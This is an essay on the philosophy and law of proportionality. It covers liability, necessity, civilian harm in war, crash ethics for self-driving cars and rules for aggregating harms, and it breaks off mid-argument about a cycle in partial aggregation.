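# Why proportionality judgements are hard to turn into rules: what must be known to weigh harms to different people in real time

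## What a proportionality judgement is and what a formula for it would need

Proportionality is the requirement that the harm an act causes not be excessive in relation to the harm it prevents or the good it achieves. Philosophers apply it to self-defence, punishment and war. It also appears in the law on criminal punishment, in constitutional cases about statutes that restrict a right, and in the rules armed forces must follow when an attack on a military target would also kill civilians. A proportionality judgement is a verdict on whether the harm in a particular case is excessive. People reach such verdicts all the time, sometimes within seconds, and often can't say exactly how. Formalising the judgement would mean stating it as a procedure that takes specified inputs and returns a verdict, and that a clerk or a computer could follow without further judgement.

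Proportionality can require people to accept wrongful harm, even death. McMahan's *Liability, Proportionality, and the Number of Aggressors* opens with two cases. In one, a culpable attacker is about to kill a woman, and her only defence would also kill five innocent bystanders as a side effect. She must let herself be wrongly killed. In the other, the victim can avoid a painful and wrongful pinch only by killing the pincher, and must put up with the pinch instead.

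Both acts of defence are disproportionate, but for different reasons. The five bystanders have done nothing, so they are not liable to any harm. The pincher is liable to some defensive harm, meaning that a limited amount would not wrong him, given what he is doing, but death is far more than that. McMahan uses "wide proportionality" for the limit on harm to people who are not liable to it, and "narrow proportionality" for the limit on harm to people who are liable to some.

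A formula would need separate tests for the narrow and wide limits. In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan argues that the narrow limit sometimes permits more harm than the act prevents. One may kill a torturer if nothing else will stop the torture, although death is worse than the torture would have been. Under the wide limit, harming someone who is not liable requires a lesser-evil justification, which means the harm prevented must be substantially greater than the harm caused. Killing one person to stop the torture is therefore acceptable if that person is the torturer but not if they are a passer-by.

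On McMahan's account, an act that breaches the wide limit is always wrong, but one that breaches the narrow limit may still be permissible. Suppose a man is liable to harm up to an amount *x*, and stopping the threat he poses requires inflicting *x* + *n*. He is not liable to the extra *n*, but if the threat is bad enough, inflicting that extra harm on him may be the lesser evil.

### Proportionality and necessity

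Necessity is the separate requirement that no acceptable alternative would do less harm. Legal writers often confuse it with proportionality, as McMahan documents in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*. He explains that judging necessity means comparing the act with other means of reaching the same end, while judging proportionality means comparing the act's good effects with its bad ones. In his example, a soldier on the unjust side of a war is about to launch a weapon that will kill 1,000 soldiers on the just side. The potential victims have two equally reliable ways to stop him: one causes an injury from which he will soon recover, and the other leaves him in chronic pain for life. Choosing the second would be unnecessary but hardly disproportionate, since one attacker's chronic pain is not an excessive harm when inflicting it saves 1,000 lives.

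A defence can also be necessary but disproportionate, as with the woman and the bystanders, where the only defence available does too much harm. This is in a way harsher than the case of an unnecessary defence, because the defender has no better plan to switch to and has to accept the threatened harm.

Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, relates the two requirements in a form that already looks like the beginnings of an algorithm. Take an act *a*, add up its relevant benefits *B*(*a*) and its relevant harms *H*(*a*), and subtract to get a net effect:

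*N*(*a*) = *B*(*a*) − *H*(*a*)

The act is proportionate if *N*(*a*) is sufficiently positive. It is necessary if *N*(*a*) is better than the net effect of any alternative way of achieving the same benefits. In the subtraction, Hurka gives more weight to harms that the act directly causes than to the benefits it produces. One scoring function would then serve both requirements, with a threshold for proportionality and a ranking for necessity.

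A proportionality judgement needs a baseline from which to measure benefits and harms, and it is hard to say what that baseline should be. Hurka imagines a war that will kill 10,000 civilians and remove a dictator who would otherwise have killed 100,000. The relevant figure is the net saving of 90,000 lives, which depends on a claim about what would have happened without the war. The natural baseline is whatever the state would otherwise have done, but McMahan objects that a state that would otherwise have committed genocide could then justify almost any destruction by going to war instead. Hurka proposes measuring from the least beneficial alternative that is morally permitted. McMahan replies with the case of a state that would have collected debts from poor countries if it had not gone to war. On Hurka's baseline, the relief of those debtors would help to offset the killing of bystanders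 in a war somewhere else, which seems arbitrary.

McMahan long favoured the simplest baseline, that the agent does nothing to prevent the harm. He has since given up on a general answer, persuaded by unpublished work in which Ben Bronner concludes that "different counterfactuals are relevant in different cases". This is an obstacle for anyone writing a procedure, and it arises before any question about the value of a life. In many practical cases, though, the baseline is obvious enough (the gate stays shut, the missile stays on its rail) that the puzzle causes no difficulty.

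### The rule in the law of war

The law of war includes this requirement in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions whose text the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits any attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers call this civilian harm incidental harm. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) presents the same rule as customary law that applies in both international and non-international conflicts. The rule covers only wide proportionality, and nothing else in the law of war sets a proportionality limit on harm to enemy combatants.

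The words "expected" and "anticipated" matter because commanders must apply the rule before they know the outcome. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, describes such a rule as *ex ante*. The test is how a reasonable commander would have assessed the information reasonably available at the time. An attack may therefore have been lawful even if it killed thirty people whom nobody could have known about, or unlawful even if by luck it killed no one. A formula for this rule has to take estimates as its inputs, because there are no casualty counts at the moment of decision.

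The Protocol also separates the two requirements. Under Article 57, those who plan an attack must take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, which is a necessity requirement. They must also refrain from any attack whose expected incidental harm would be excessive. The ICRC holds that an attack must meet both conditions for the civilian harm it causes to be lawful. A commander who has chosen the least harmful weapon available and the quietest hour of the night has met only the first. The judgement continues after the order to attack, because the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent on the way that the harm would be excessive.

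*Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) breaks the assessment into steps. The planner identifies the reasonably foreseeable harm from the attack, gives it a weight, compares that with the weight of the anticipated military advantage, and decides whether the harm is excessive. A flowchart of these steps would still leave the planner to judge how much weight to give the harm and whether it is excessive.

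### What a formula would have to contain

A complete procedure needs a list of inputs, a way to estimate them, a common measure for benefits and harms, and a limit on how much harm a given benefit can justify. It must also produce an answer in time to affect the decision.

A formula for proportionality would need more inputs than the number of deaths. On Hurka's account, most kinds of harm count against a war, but many kinds of benefit don't count for it. For example, a war is no more justified if hiring by arms factories would pull the world economy out of recession. But suppose Saddam Hussein had seized Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait and used the oil to drive up world prices. Hurka thinks many people would then count preventing the economic damage in favour of fighting him. The good is the same in both cases, but the recovery comes from the means of fighting, while the lower oil price comes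 from achieving the war's just aim. So the formula's inputs would have to include how each effect comes about. McMahan's list of what changes the wide limit similarly includes whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the person harmed is also the person who benefits, and whether the harm falls on one person or is spread over many.

The effects of an act are hard to estimate beforehand and, less obviously, afterwards. Once a war is over, one can count the dead but still only guess at what would have happened otherwise.

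A formula would also need a common measure for the things being weighed. Diakonia's *The principle of proportionality* calls the law-of-war rule one of the hardest to apply because the two things it balances have little to do with each other. McMahan considers a procedure that scores harm to civilians on one scale and military advantage on another, matches the scales point for point, and permits an attack only if its advantage scores higher than its harm by some margin. A computer could run this procedure, but McMahan thinks it gives wrong answers. An attack might raise the chance of victory by one percentage point and kill a certain number of civilians. If that was too many deaths in the Falklands War, fought over thinly populated islands, the matched scales make it too many for the Allies in the Second World War as well. McMahan finds this clearly mistaken, because a point of advantage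 is worth only as much as the victory it brings closer. The example is useful beyond the law of war because it separates the question of whether someone can write a formula from the question of whether the formula agrees with the judgement it is meant to replace.

Even after everything is on one scale, someone still has to choose the limit. Gillard calls "excessive" a wide but not indeterminate standard. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes an attack a war crime only where the harm would be "clearly excessive", so the limit differs between planning an attack and prosecuting someone for it.

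Gillard notes that some attacks follow a deliberate process with time for careful estimates, while others happen in the heat of battle. The rule applies to both, but the amount of information that counts as reasonably available changes.

### Five things people mean by "it can't be formalised"

Someone who says that nobody can turn proportionality into a formula may be making any of these claims:

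1. The facts are missing. Nobody knows how many people are in the building.
2. There is no time. The facts are obtainable and the procedure is sound, but the answer would come too late to act on.
3. People disagree about the weights. They could agree on every fact and still differ on how many soldiers' lives balance one civilian's.
4. No consistent score exists. Even a single person's considered verdicts may fit no assignment of numbers to options, for instance because she judges A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.
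5. Rules can't express the judgement. An experienced person may get case after case right, and yet every general statement of how she does it goes wrong somewhere.

These problems have different remedies. Better sensors help with missing facts and a faster computer helps with the lack of time, but neither resolves a dispute over weights. A legislature could settle that dispute, at least for official purposes, by choosing the weights. If no consistent score exists, no formula that relies on scoring can work, but other kinds of rules, such as a ranked list of prohibitions, remain possible. Only the fifth claim, taken strictly, means that formalising is impossible.

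Hurka denies that his arguments supply a "precise algorithm" and gives two separate reasons, that facts are missing and that the weights are disputed. He still thinks many cases are clear. Using force to stop the Rwandan genocide would have been proportionate, whatever the exact weight given to each life. Where people do disagree, he traces the disagreement to identifiable questions, such as how much the death of an enemy conscript should count. This is somewhat encouraging for people writing rules, because it suggests that the judgement has parts they can argue about one at a time.

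### An invented example: the dam

In an invented case with simple numbers, a dam operator can open a spillway. If she leaves it shut, there is a 5% chance that the dam fails and kills 40 villagers downstream. Opening it removes that risk but floods a campsite, which a dam failure would not reach. There is a 25% chance that eight campers are there together. If they are, each has a 50% chance of dying in the flood.

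Multiplying each possible loss by its probability gives the expected deaths:

- Spillway shut: 0.05 × 40 = 2
- Spillway open: 0.25 × 8 × 0.5 = 1

If fewer expected deaths were all that mattered, she should open the spillway. Minimising expected deaths is already a decision rule (a formalised procedure for selecting one of the available acts), and she could apply it with simple arithmetic. But it isn't obviously a proportionality judgement. Opening the spillway would kill people who are in no danger from the dam, and a lesser-evil justification requires the harm prevented to be *substantially* greater than the harm done. McMahan attaches no number to "substantially". Hurka describes moral views on which one may not kill an innocent person to save two others, though one might to save a hundred or a thousand. But he says this of direct killing, and just war theory is more lenient about deaths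 that are foreseen but not intended, as the campers' deaths would be. People who accept all these principles could still disagree about whether preventing two deaths for each one caused as a side effect is enough.

The operator would also want to know whether the campers walked past a sign closing the site, whether it would matter if they had, and whether the villagers know they live under a weak dam. She would have to decide whether she may add up forty small risks and weigh the total against eight larger ones. The 5% might come from an engineer's model or a hunch, and the 25% from a booking sheet or last summer's average. The figures also leave out injuries, houses and drowned livestock, which she would have to weigh against lives somehow. Judging necessity requires knowing whether she could sound a siren first or open the gate halfway. If a phone call to the campsite would settle whether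 anyone is there, she needs to know how long the call would take and how the 5% risk would change in the meantime.

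## Who would be harmed: the facts about people that count, and those that must not

The dam operator counted every possible death equally, regardless of who the people were or how they came to be there. Few people who write about proportionality think such a count is enough. Suppose three robbers are trying to kill a woman for her wallet. Kauppinen (2020), in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, holds that one may kill all three if nothing less will save her, even if they would later have become upright citizens. If only numbers mattered, killing three people to save one would be wrong, but the robbers, unlike the woman, are liable to the harm.

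### Liability and its degrees

McMahan (2014), in *Proportionality and Just Cause*, holds that a person is liable to defensive harm only if his own conduct meets two conditions. His action must potentially cause unjustified harm to others, and he must be morally responsible for that risk, which he isn't if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. People meet both conditions to different degrees. Someone who bears minimal responsibility for a minor threat is not normally liable to much more harm than he would cause, but someone who culpably threatens many people with death may be liable to a harm even worse than a painless death.

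Liability also depends on the defender's options. Suppose a murderer attacks someone whose only weapon is certain to kill. On McMahan's account, the murderer is liable to be killed. If the victim also has a pistol and could stop him with a shot to the leg, the murderer is liable only to the leg wound, though he has done exactly the same thing. So a record of what a person has done would not be enough to determine his liability. McMahan considers an alternative in which conduct alone determines liability and necessity is a separate test, and he allows that the choice may make no substantive difference. The alternative would make some difference to a programmer, who could first set the maximum harm each person is liable to and then check for less harmful options.

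It is also unclear how much responsibility is enough. In an example of McMahan's, a man keeps his car in good order and drives carefully, but a freak event sends it veering towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up with him inside. McMahan holds that the driver is liable to be killed because he chose to do something risky and the risk came about. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, finds this hard to accept, because the pedestrian has no right that careful drivers stay off the road, so the driver did nothing forbidden in exposing her to that small risk. If the steering has seized, he is in effect a passenger in an out-of-control vehicle, and hitting her would hardly be his action. If he took his eyes off the road for a moment, Rodin thinks it more plausible that he is liable. Whether she would wrong him by killing him could therefore depend on what went wrong inside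 the car, which she cannot find out before the car reaches her.

Rodin and McMahan also disagree about how degrees of responsibility affect the permitted harm. Rodin accepts a sliding scale for property. If a man is about to cause a wrongful loss of $1,000, but half of the loss is another person's doing, he is liable to $500 worth of defensive harm. For threats to life, Rodin thinks any degree of responsibility is enough to make an attacker fully liable. A victim may therefore kill a criminally insane attacker, or an assassin acting under extreme duress, even though the attacker is barely responsible. Rodin explains that courts can make good a property loss later, which is a reason to leave doubtful cases to them, but nobody can compensate the dead. McMahan keeps the sliding scale even for lethal threats, and thinks a defender may have to use less force, or accept more risk, against an attacker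 with a partial excuse. For lethal threats, then, McMahan's version of the formula multiplies by the degree of responsibility, while Rodin's only requires it to be above zero.

The person most responsible for a threat is not always the one a defender may harm. Rodin imagines a health minister whose fraud causes a financial crisis in the hospitals, leading one of them to release a dangerous psychopath who attacks someone. Rodin thinks the victim may kill the psychopath but may not use the minister as a human shield, even though the minister is more responsible. Closeness to the threat may matter in its own right, but Rodin admits that this is hard to explain in theory, and he doubts that intuitions about cases will settle it.

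### How the harm comes about

Rodin lists fourteen factors that bear on liability, eight about the person who threatens harm and six about the person who defends against it. They include the size of each harm, each side's intentions and responsibility for the threat, and any duty of care. He argues that the same fourteen decide whether harming someone who isn't liable is the lesser evil, but that the two tests use them differently. A person must be responsible for the threat to be liable, whereas in a lesser-evil judgement responsibility only changes how much a harm weighs. The tests also count different consequences. If a would-be murderer is a famous surgeon on whom five other lives depend, this doesn't affect his liability, but it does affect whether killing him is the lesser evil.

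So one list of inputs could serve for both narrow and wide proportionality, which is useful for anyone designing a procedure. But Rodin requires the factors on the threatening side to exceed those on the defending side "in the relevant way", and a programmer would have to replace that phrase with a function to turn the list into a calculation.

One of the fourteen is whether someone causes a harm or allows it. Rodin imagines a man standing at the edge of a precipice. An attacker is running to tackle him, which would break several of his ribs. If the man shoots the attacker dead, the death counts more heavily against his defence than if he steps aside and lets the attacker fall to his death. Similarly, the dam operator would kill the campers by releasing the water, but would only fail to save the villagers by doing nothing.

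Intention matters too, since harm done as a means is harder to justify than the same harm done as a side effect. Someone who grabs a bystander as a human shield needs the bystander to be there, but the dam operator's plan would work better if the campsite were empty.

Consent is separate from liability, because a person can freely agree to a risk without having threatened anyone. McMahan lists it as its own justification. Even without consent, a fair warning can weaken someone's complaint. Kauppinen takes this idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose example is a scheme to move hazardous material to a safe place. Someone harmed by the scheme may have no complaint if they had ample warning and a genuine opportunity to avoid the danger. If the campers walked past a sign closing the site, they have a weaker complaint than campers who had paid for a pitch, but only if they could read the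 sign and had somewhere else to sleep.

People can also put themselves, or others, in the way of an attack. Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), considers civilians who gather round a military installation to deter an attack on it. They arguably take on some of the responsibility for their own deaths, so those deaths count for less. But they still count for something, so an attacker choosing between two equally important targets should choose the one without the shields.

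Civilians whom an army uses as shields against their will are a harder case. Some writers on the Vietnam War held the guerrillas who hid among peasants responsible for the peasants' deaths, but under Additional Protocol I, attackers keep their obligations even when the enemy breaks the rules. Hurka describes a range of possible discounts for harms that result from other people's wrongful choices, from none to total, and finds no argument that settles which is right. He firmly rejects only the total discount, because it would have let NATO defend Czechoslovakia in 1968, knowing that nuclear war would follow, and attribute all the deaths to the Soviet Union. Depending on which of the remaining views one takes, the sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War may have been unobjectionable or grossly disproportionate, and better information about Iraq would not settle which.

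### Which benefits may enter the comparison

Hurka also restricts the benefits that count in favour of a war to those that belong to its just causes, meaning the wrongs it may legitimately aim to prevent or put right. This is why the protection of Saudi oil counted and the arms-factory boom did not. Faster scientific research doesn't count either, nor does the satisfaction of soldiers who are tired of training and want real combat.

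Some just causes, such as resisting an invasion, are sufficient to make war permissible if the other conditions hold. Others are only contributing causes, which can't justify starting a war but do count once there is a sufficient cause. Hurka thinks most people would put the Taliban's repression of Afghan women in this second group. On this view, a war fought only to end the repression would have been wrong, but once the Taliban's harbouring of terrorists had provided a sufficient cause, the benefit to women helped make the war proportionate.

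Harms are not restricted in this way, but this is partly offset because distant benefits count in full while distant harms may not. For example, if a nation's successful defence encourages its neighbours to arm and eventually to fight one another, Hurka doubts that the resulting harm weighs heavily against the nation's right to defend itself.

Whether a benefit counts can depend on how it comes about. After the Gulf War, it looked as if the Oslo Accords might help to resolve the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Hurka would not have counted a resolution in the war's favour, because it would have come from building a coalition of Western and Arab states, not from liberating Kuwait. But if the later Iraq War had encouraged a settlement by ending Iraq's payments to the families of Palestinian suicide bombers, that benefit would have counted, because cutting off support for terrorism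 is a legitimate aim.

Hurka can find no principle behind his list of contributing causes. Rodin thinks the principle is that a benefit counts towards a person's liability to be harmed only if it consists in averting a harm for which that person is responsible. This excludes the economic boom and the Israeli settlement but includes an end to lesser forms of oppression. Deterrence fits less easily, and Rodin includes it by assuming that part of the harm an aggressor does is to weaken the norm against aggression.

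For harm to people who aren't liable, Rodin allows more benefits to count, but not those that come from the unintended harm itself. During Israel's 2008 campaign in Gaza, some officials suggested that the incidental harm to residents made the operation more effective by discouraging support for future Hamas attacks. Under Rodin's principle, that effect can't help justify the harm. Someone writing a procedure would probably prefer Rodin's test to Hurka's list, because a test can handle cases that nobody thought to list.

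### A state's own people and the enemy's

Hurka thinks that once a war has begun, a state may kill virtually any number of enemy soldiers to save one of its own soldiers or civilians. Enemy civilians are a harder case, because they have done nothing to give up their protection, but Hurka argues that a government may still give its own civilians somewhat more weight. He starts from the thought that a father may save his daughter rather than several strangers. This doesn't show that the father may kill strangers to save her, and bombs kill people, so Hurka adds a case in which someone can stop an attacker only with a grenade that will also kill innocent bystanders. If the victim is his daughter, Hurka thinks he may throw it even if it kills more than one bystander, because their deaths are a side effect. He concludes by analogy that a state may kill somewhat more enemy civilians as a side effect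 of saving a smaller number of its own, though he doesn't say how many more.

Hurka does give a rough rate of one to one for weighing a state's own soldiers against enemy civilians. He gives the soldiers' lives more weight because they are fellow citizens for whom their commanders have a special responsibility, but less because they are soldiers, and volunteers have accepted a risk of death that enemy civilians have not. He can't find a common value for comparing these considerations, and neither seems clearly stronger to him, so he treats them as about equal. On this view, killing 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers isn't necessarily disproportionate, but killing significantly more civilians than the number of soldiers saved is wrong. The rate reflects uncertainty more than measurement, so a programmer who entered it as exactly 1.0 would be claiming more precision than Hurka does.

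Even a rough rate can rule out some tactics, though. In the Kosovo campaign, NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet, out of reach of Yugoslav anti-aircraft fire, and its bombing was less accurate as a result. Hurka finds it hard to believe that occasionally flying lower would have caused more NATO deaths than it prevented among Yugoslav civilians.

*Partiality and Weighing Harm to Non-Combatants* (Lefkowitz, 2009) argues that soldiers should weigh harm to all civilians equally. Lefkowitz is answering both Hurka and the philosopher Frances Kamm, who thinks that a pilot choosing between two equally useful raids should kill 200 enemy civilians rather than 100 from his own country. Lefkowitz objects to the comparison with parents and children, because an example meant to show how far citizens may favour one another should be about citizens. He imagines a runaway trolley that will kill either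 one compatriot or five foreigners, and his intuition is that nobody may direct it at the five. David Miller, a prominent defender of partiality to compatriots, agrees that nationality should make no difference in a case like this. Lefkowitz also thinks that a New York policeman surely could not justifiably kill three innocent German tourists, even unintentionally, to save one American. He suspects that people excuse the father with the grenade rather than think him justified.

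Lefkowitz's examples seem closer to the choice a pilot faces, and without the daughter example Hurka has little support for his view. If Lefkowitz is right, the one-to-one rate is also harder to defend, because shared citizenship was part of the reason for giving the soldiers that much weight. Without it, only the commander's responsibility for his troops offsets the fact that they are soldiers, so a civilian should probably count for more than a soldier.

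Lefkowitz leaves open whether harm to civilians could count for less on other grounds, such as when enemy fighters have wrongly taken cover among them or when the civilians share responsibility for their state's unjust war. Both discounts would depend on someone's conduct rather than on nationality.

### Age, sex and social status

Whether nationality should count is open to argument, but many people hold that age, sex and social status must not count at all. A very large survey seemed to find that the public wanted them to count. The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT launched in 2016, showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing legally, among other things. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues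 analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents also had weaker preferences for sparing people of higher status, the physically fit and women.

The respondents had selected themselves, and many were young, male and college-educated. A more serious problem is that the website made them choose which group to spare. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both groups equally, and most people chose it for traits such as sex and social status. The survey also supplied facts that no car would have, such as who was a doctor and who was certain to die. One of its characters was a criminal, whom respondents spared less often than a dog. This makes no sense as a judgement of liability,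 since he had nothing to do with the brakes failing. Perhaps respondents thought he deserved to die, but McMahan separates desert from liability because liability always concerns preventing or putting right a particular wrong for which the person is responsible.

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. The ninth prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, sex or physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Part of this became law in the Act on Autonomous Driving of 12 July 2021. As enacted, it required a vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the vehicle could not avoid endangering one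 human life or another, the system was not to give any weight to personal characteristics.

Age and health can affect the size and likelihood of a harm. A child who dies usually loses more years of life than a pensioner, and a frail person is more likely to die from the same impact. A formula that minimised expected years of life lost would use both facts. The case for banning the use of these traits is that a state shouldn't rank its citizens' lives by age or health, even if the ranking would save some years of life overall. The ban is one of the few parts of the judgement that is easy to formalise, at least on paper, because the programmer just omits the variable.

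The commission's ninth rule also forbids people who take part in creating the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who don't. This limit somewhat resembles liability, but it depends on participation rather than blame. A car can usually distinguish its own passengers from someone on a park bench.

### Two people who run into the road

Blame is much harder to see. Suppose a man vaults a wall and lands in front of a truck. The driver can't brake in time, and can only hit him or swerve onto the footpath, where someone else is walking. The man may be racing a friend home and not have bothered to look, or he may be running from someone with a knife.

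On Kauppinen's account, the racer is liable to the risk and the fugitive isn't. A person is responsible for creating a dangerous situation if he acted voluntarily, was in a position to know that his action risked creating it, and could have done something else without unreasonable sacrifice. The fugitive had no such alternative, like the people fleeing a terrorist attack in Kauppinen's own example. So the driver should not swerve into the walker to spare the racer, but the walker and the fugitive have equal claims.

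Responsibility can even outweigh the number of people at risk. In Kauppinen's main example, three students racing home from a party jump into the path of a truck. He thinks it would be wrong to swerve towards a man on the footpath to save them. He then replaces the students with three marathon runners who have followed misleading signs onto a road open to traffic. They are as innocent as the man on the footpath, so the driver should swerve and put one life at risk instead of three.

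A camera on the truck might record the same leap whether the man was racing or fleeing. Kauppinen thinks that people are fairly good at telling recklessness from bad luck, but that the vehicles of 2020 and their near successors could not do so in real time. Better software could improve on this, but if the man with the knife is still behind the wall, neither the software nor a human driver can know about him. A rule that treated everyone who runs into the road as liable would be unfair to the fugitive, but if the rule treated nobody as liable, the man on the footpath might be harmed because of the students' race.

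The forbidden traits are often visible. A system can make a fair guess at a pedestrian's age and sex from a camera image, and sometimes at their social status from their clothes. In both of Kauppinen's examples, the driver works out what is going on partly from how the runners look. The driver relies on the students' appearance and the time of year in one example, and on the marathon runners' clothes in the other. A person can reasonably make these inferences, but a system that learned to guess recklessness from appearance might just learn that young men are reckless, which would indirectly bring age and sex back into the calculation. Consent is also hard to see, since a picture of the campers' tents would not show the dam operator whether anyone had read the sign.

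## How many would be harmed: when harms to different people can be added up

When the dam operator compared two expected deaths with one, she assumed she could add up the deaths of different people. Hardly anyone would object to this if she had to choose between forty certain deaths and eight. Adding becomes more doubtful when the harms differ in size, such as one death against a great many broken wrists, and a few philosophers reject it even for deaths. To set probability aside for now, suppose everyone knows exactly what each act would do to each person.

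Most of the literature is about rescues, in which someone can help one group or another but not both. A rule for rescues doesn't automatically apply to proportionality. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, points out that one can think a rescuer should help a crowd rather than one person, and still deny that he may kill that person to help the crowd.

### Do numbers count at all?

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having a supply of a drug that six people will die without. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would flip a coin to give each person an even chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

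Taurek's argument starts from a version of the case in which David owns the drug. Taurek thinks David may take it himself without wronging anyone. If somebody told David that five deaths would be worse than his own, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" Taurek then argues that someone else who owned the drug could do for David whatever David may do for himself. He also thinks he could save David if David were his friend. He says a duty to save five lives would have to be very feeble if merely liking someone could cancel it. An army doctor with enough of the drug for five soldiers can't leave them to die just because he would rather save a friend.

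Taurek also argues that each of the five would lose his own life, and none would lose any more because four others died too. Similarly, many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone. Taurek would carry five valuable objects out of a fire rather than one, but he cares about people's losses because of what each loss means to the person who suffers it.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replies that David is permitted to save *himself*, and that a bystander with nothing to lose doesn't share this permission. Taurek's principle would let a bystander save one stranger's arm and leave another stranger to die, since the first stranger could permissibly have kept his own arm. Taurek accepts this, but Parfit can think of nobody else who does. In the case of friends, losing someone you love is a serious harm to you, which could excuse you from a duty that a mere preference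 would not. The army doctor has taken on a special obligation that ordinary rescuers lack.

Parfit also defends the idea that different people's suffering can be summed. Fifty headaches could be worse for one person than a migraine, and everyone understands what that means. If fifty people had one headache each, the total suffering would be about the same, although nobody would feel all of it. He thinks a rescuer who saves the larger group does treat people equally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

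Parfit seems clearly right about the permissions. His defence of sums is less conclusive. It shows that a total of suffering makes sense, but Taurek could accept that and still deny that the total matters morally.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon each offered an argument for saving the greater number that doesn't rely on adding up harms. Suppose a rescuer can save either of two strangers. Their claims balance, so he may flip a coin. Now suppose a third person is beside one of them, so he can save either one person or two. If he still flips the coin, he acts as he would if the third person weren't there. Scanlon objects that this fails to give each person's claim the same moral force. The extra claim should therefore break the tie, and the rescuer should save the two.

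Kamm returns to this argument, and to Michael Otsuka's criticism of it, in *Aggregation and two moral methods* (2005). Muñoz argues in *Each Counts for One* that it assumes not only equality but also that a choice must respond to every added claim. Taurek can reject the second assumption and say that the third person was treated equally, since he got the same 50% chance as everyone else. Doggett holds in *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* that saving the few is fair even by Kamm's and Scanlon's standards. He adds that the reason for the duty to save the many isn't obvious, even if the duty itself is.

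Taurek's view has an awkward structure, though. It implies that saving Ann is as good as saving Bob, and that saving Bob is as good as saving both Ann and Carl. But if the choice is between saving Ann alone and saving both Ann and Carl, surely one should save both. No set of scores fits all three judgements, because the two ties would make saving Ann as good as saving both her and Carl.

People who accept tie-breaking may still deny that every harm can break a tie. In one of Kamm's cases, a rescuer can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a sore throat. Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, defend the judgement that the rescuer should flip a coin. Simply choosing the second option would deprive the first person of a 50% chance of living, which Bourguignon and Mossé think no number of sore throats could outweigh.

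### Three rules on the same cases

Suppose that a death counts as a harm of 100, a lost leg as 20 and a lost finger as 2. These figures are invented, and nothing below depends on their exact size. Three rules would use them differently:

- **The sum rule.** For each act, add up the harms that people would suffer. Choose the act with the smallest total.
- **The largest-harm rule.** For each act, find the worst harm that any one person would suffer. Choose the act for which this is smallest.
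- **Partial aggregation.** Add smaller harms together against a larger one only if each is serious enough in comparison with it. Then choose as under the sum rule, leaving out the harms that are not serious enough.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, gives the best-known version of partial aggregation. Tomlin sets it out in five steps:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
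2. Two claims compete if the rescuer can't satisfy both.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. The rescuer should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, counting each in proportion to its strength.

The fourth step needs a cut-off. This example uses a tenth and ignores the extra weight for people who are badly off. With that cut-off, a lost leg is relevant to a death and a lost finger to a lost leg, but a lost finger isn't relevant to a death. The table lists what a rescuer should prevent under each rule.

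| The rescuer can prevent | Sum rule | Largest-harm rule | Partial aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 5 deaths | 5 deaths | either | 5 deaths |
| 1 death or 10 lost legs | 10 lost legs | 1 death | 10 lost legs |
| 1 death or 1,000 lost fingers | 1,000 lost fingers | 1 death | 1 death |
| 10 lost legs or 1,000 lost fingers | 1,000 lost fingers | 10 lost legs | 1,000 lost fingers |

The largest-harm rule gives no reason to save five people rather than one, because the largest harm is a death either way. A tie-breaker based on the next-worst harm would fix this, but it wouldn't help when the harms are nearly equal. *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann, 2022) considers a choice between saving one person's legs and saving one arm for each of many others. The largest-harm rule would require saving the legs, however many people would lose an arm. Voorhoeve reports that many people would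 even let one person die to save a large number from being permanently bedridden.

Most people would judge that the sum rule errs in the opposite direction. On these figures, it implies that one should let somebody die to save 51 fingers. Assigning a lower figure to a finger only raises the number of fingers needed to outweigh a life. Some readers may accept that enough fingers would outweigh a life, but most of them will reject the same conclusion about mild headaches.

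Parfit suggests that people who refuse such trades may really be giving priority to whoever would end up worst off. He tests this with a choice between saving one person who has arthritis from going blind and saving many blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness is the greater harm, but anyone left without help would have both conditions. Someone who hesitates here cares about more than the size of the harm. Voorhoeve's third step allows for this by giving stronger claims to people who would be worse off.

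Partial aggregation agrees with common judgement in the first three rows, and probably in the fourth. Its cut-off looks arbitrary, since a harm just below a tenth of the largest counts for nothing, however many people suffer it. Mann describes a smoother version, proposed by Alec Walen, in which a claim gradually loses weight as the competing claim gets stronger, until it has none.

### The cycle

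The last three rows of the table cause a problem for partial aggregation. Ten legs outweigh a life, and 1,000 fingers outweigh ten legs, but the life outweighs 1,000 fingers. Suppose each option had a single score *S*, with higher scores for better options. The verdicts would require:

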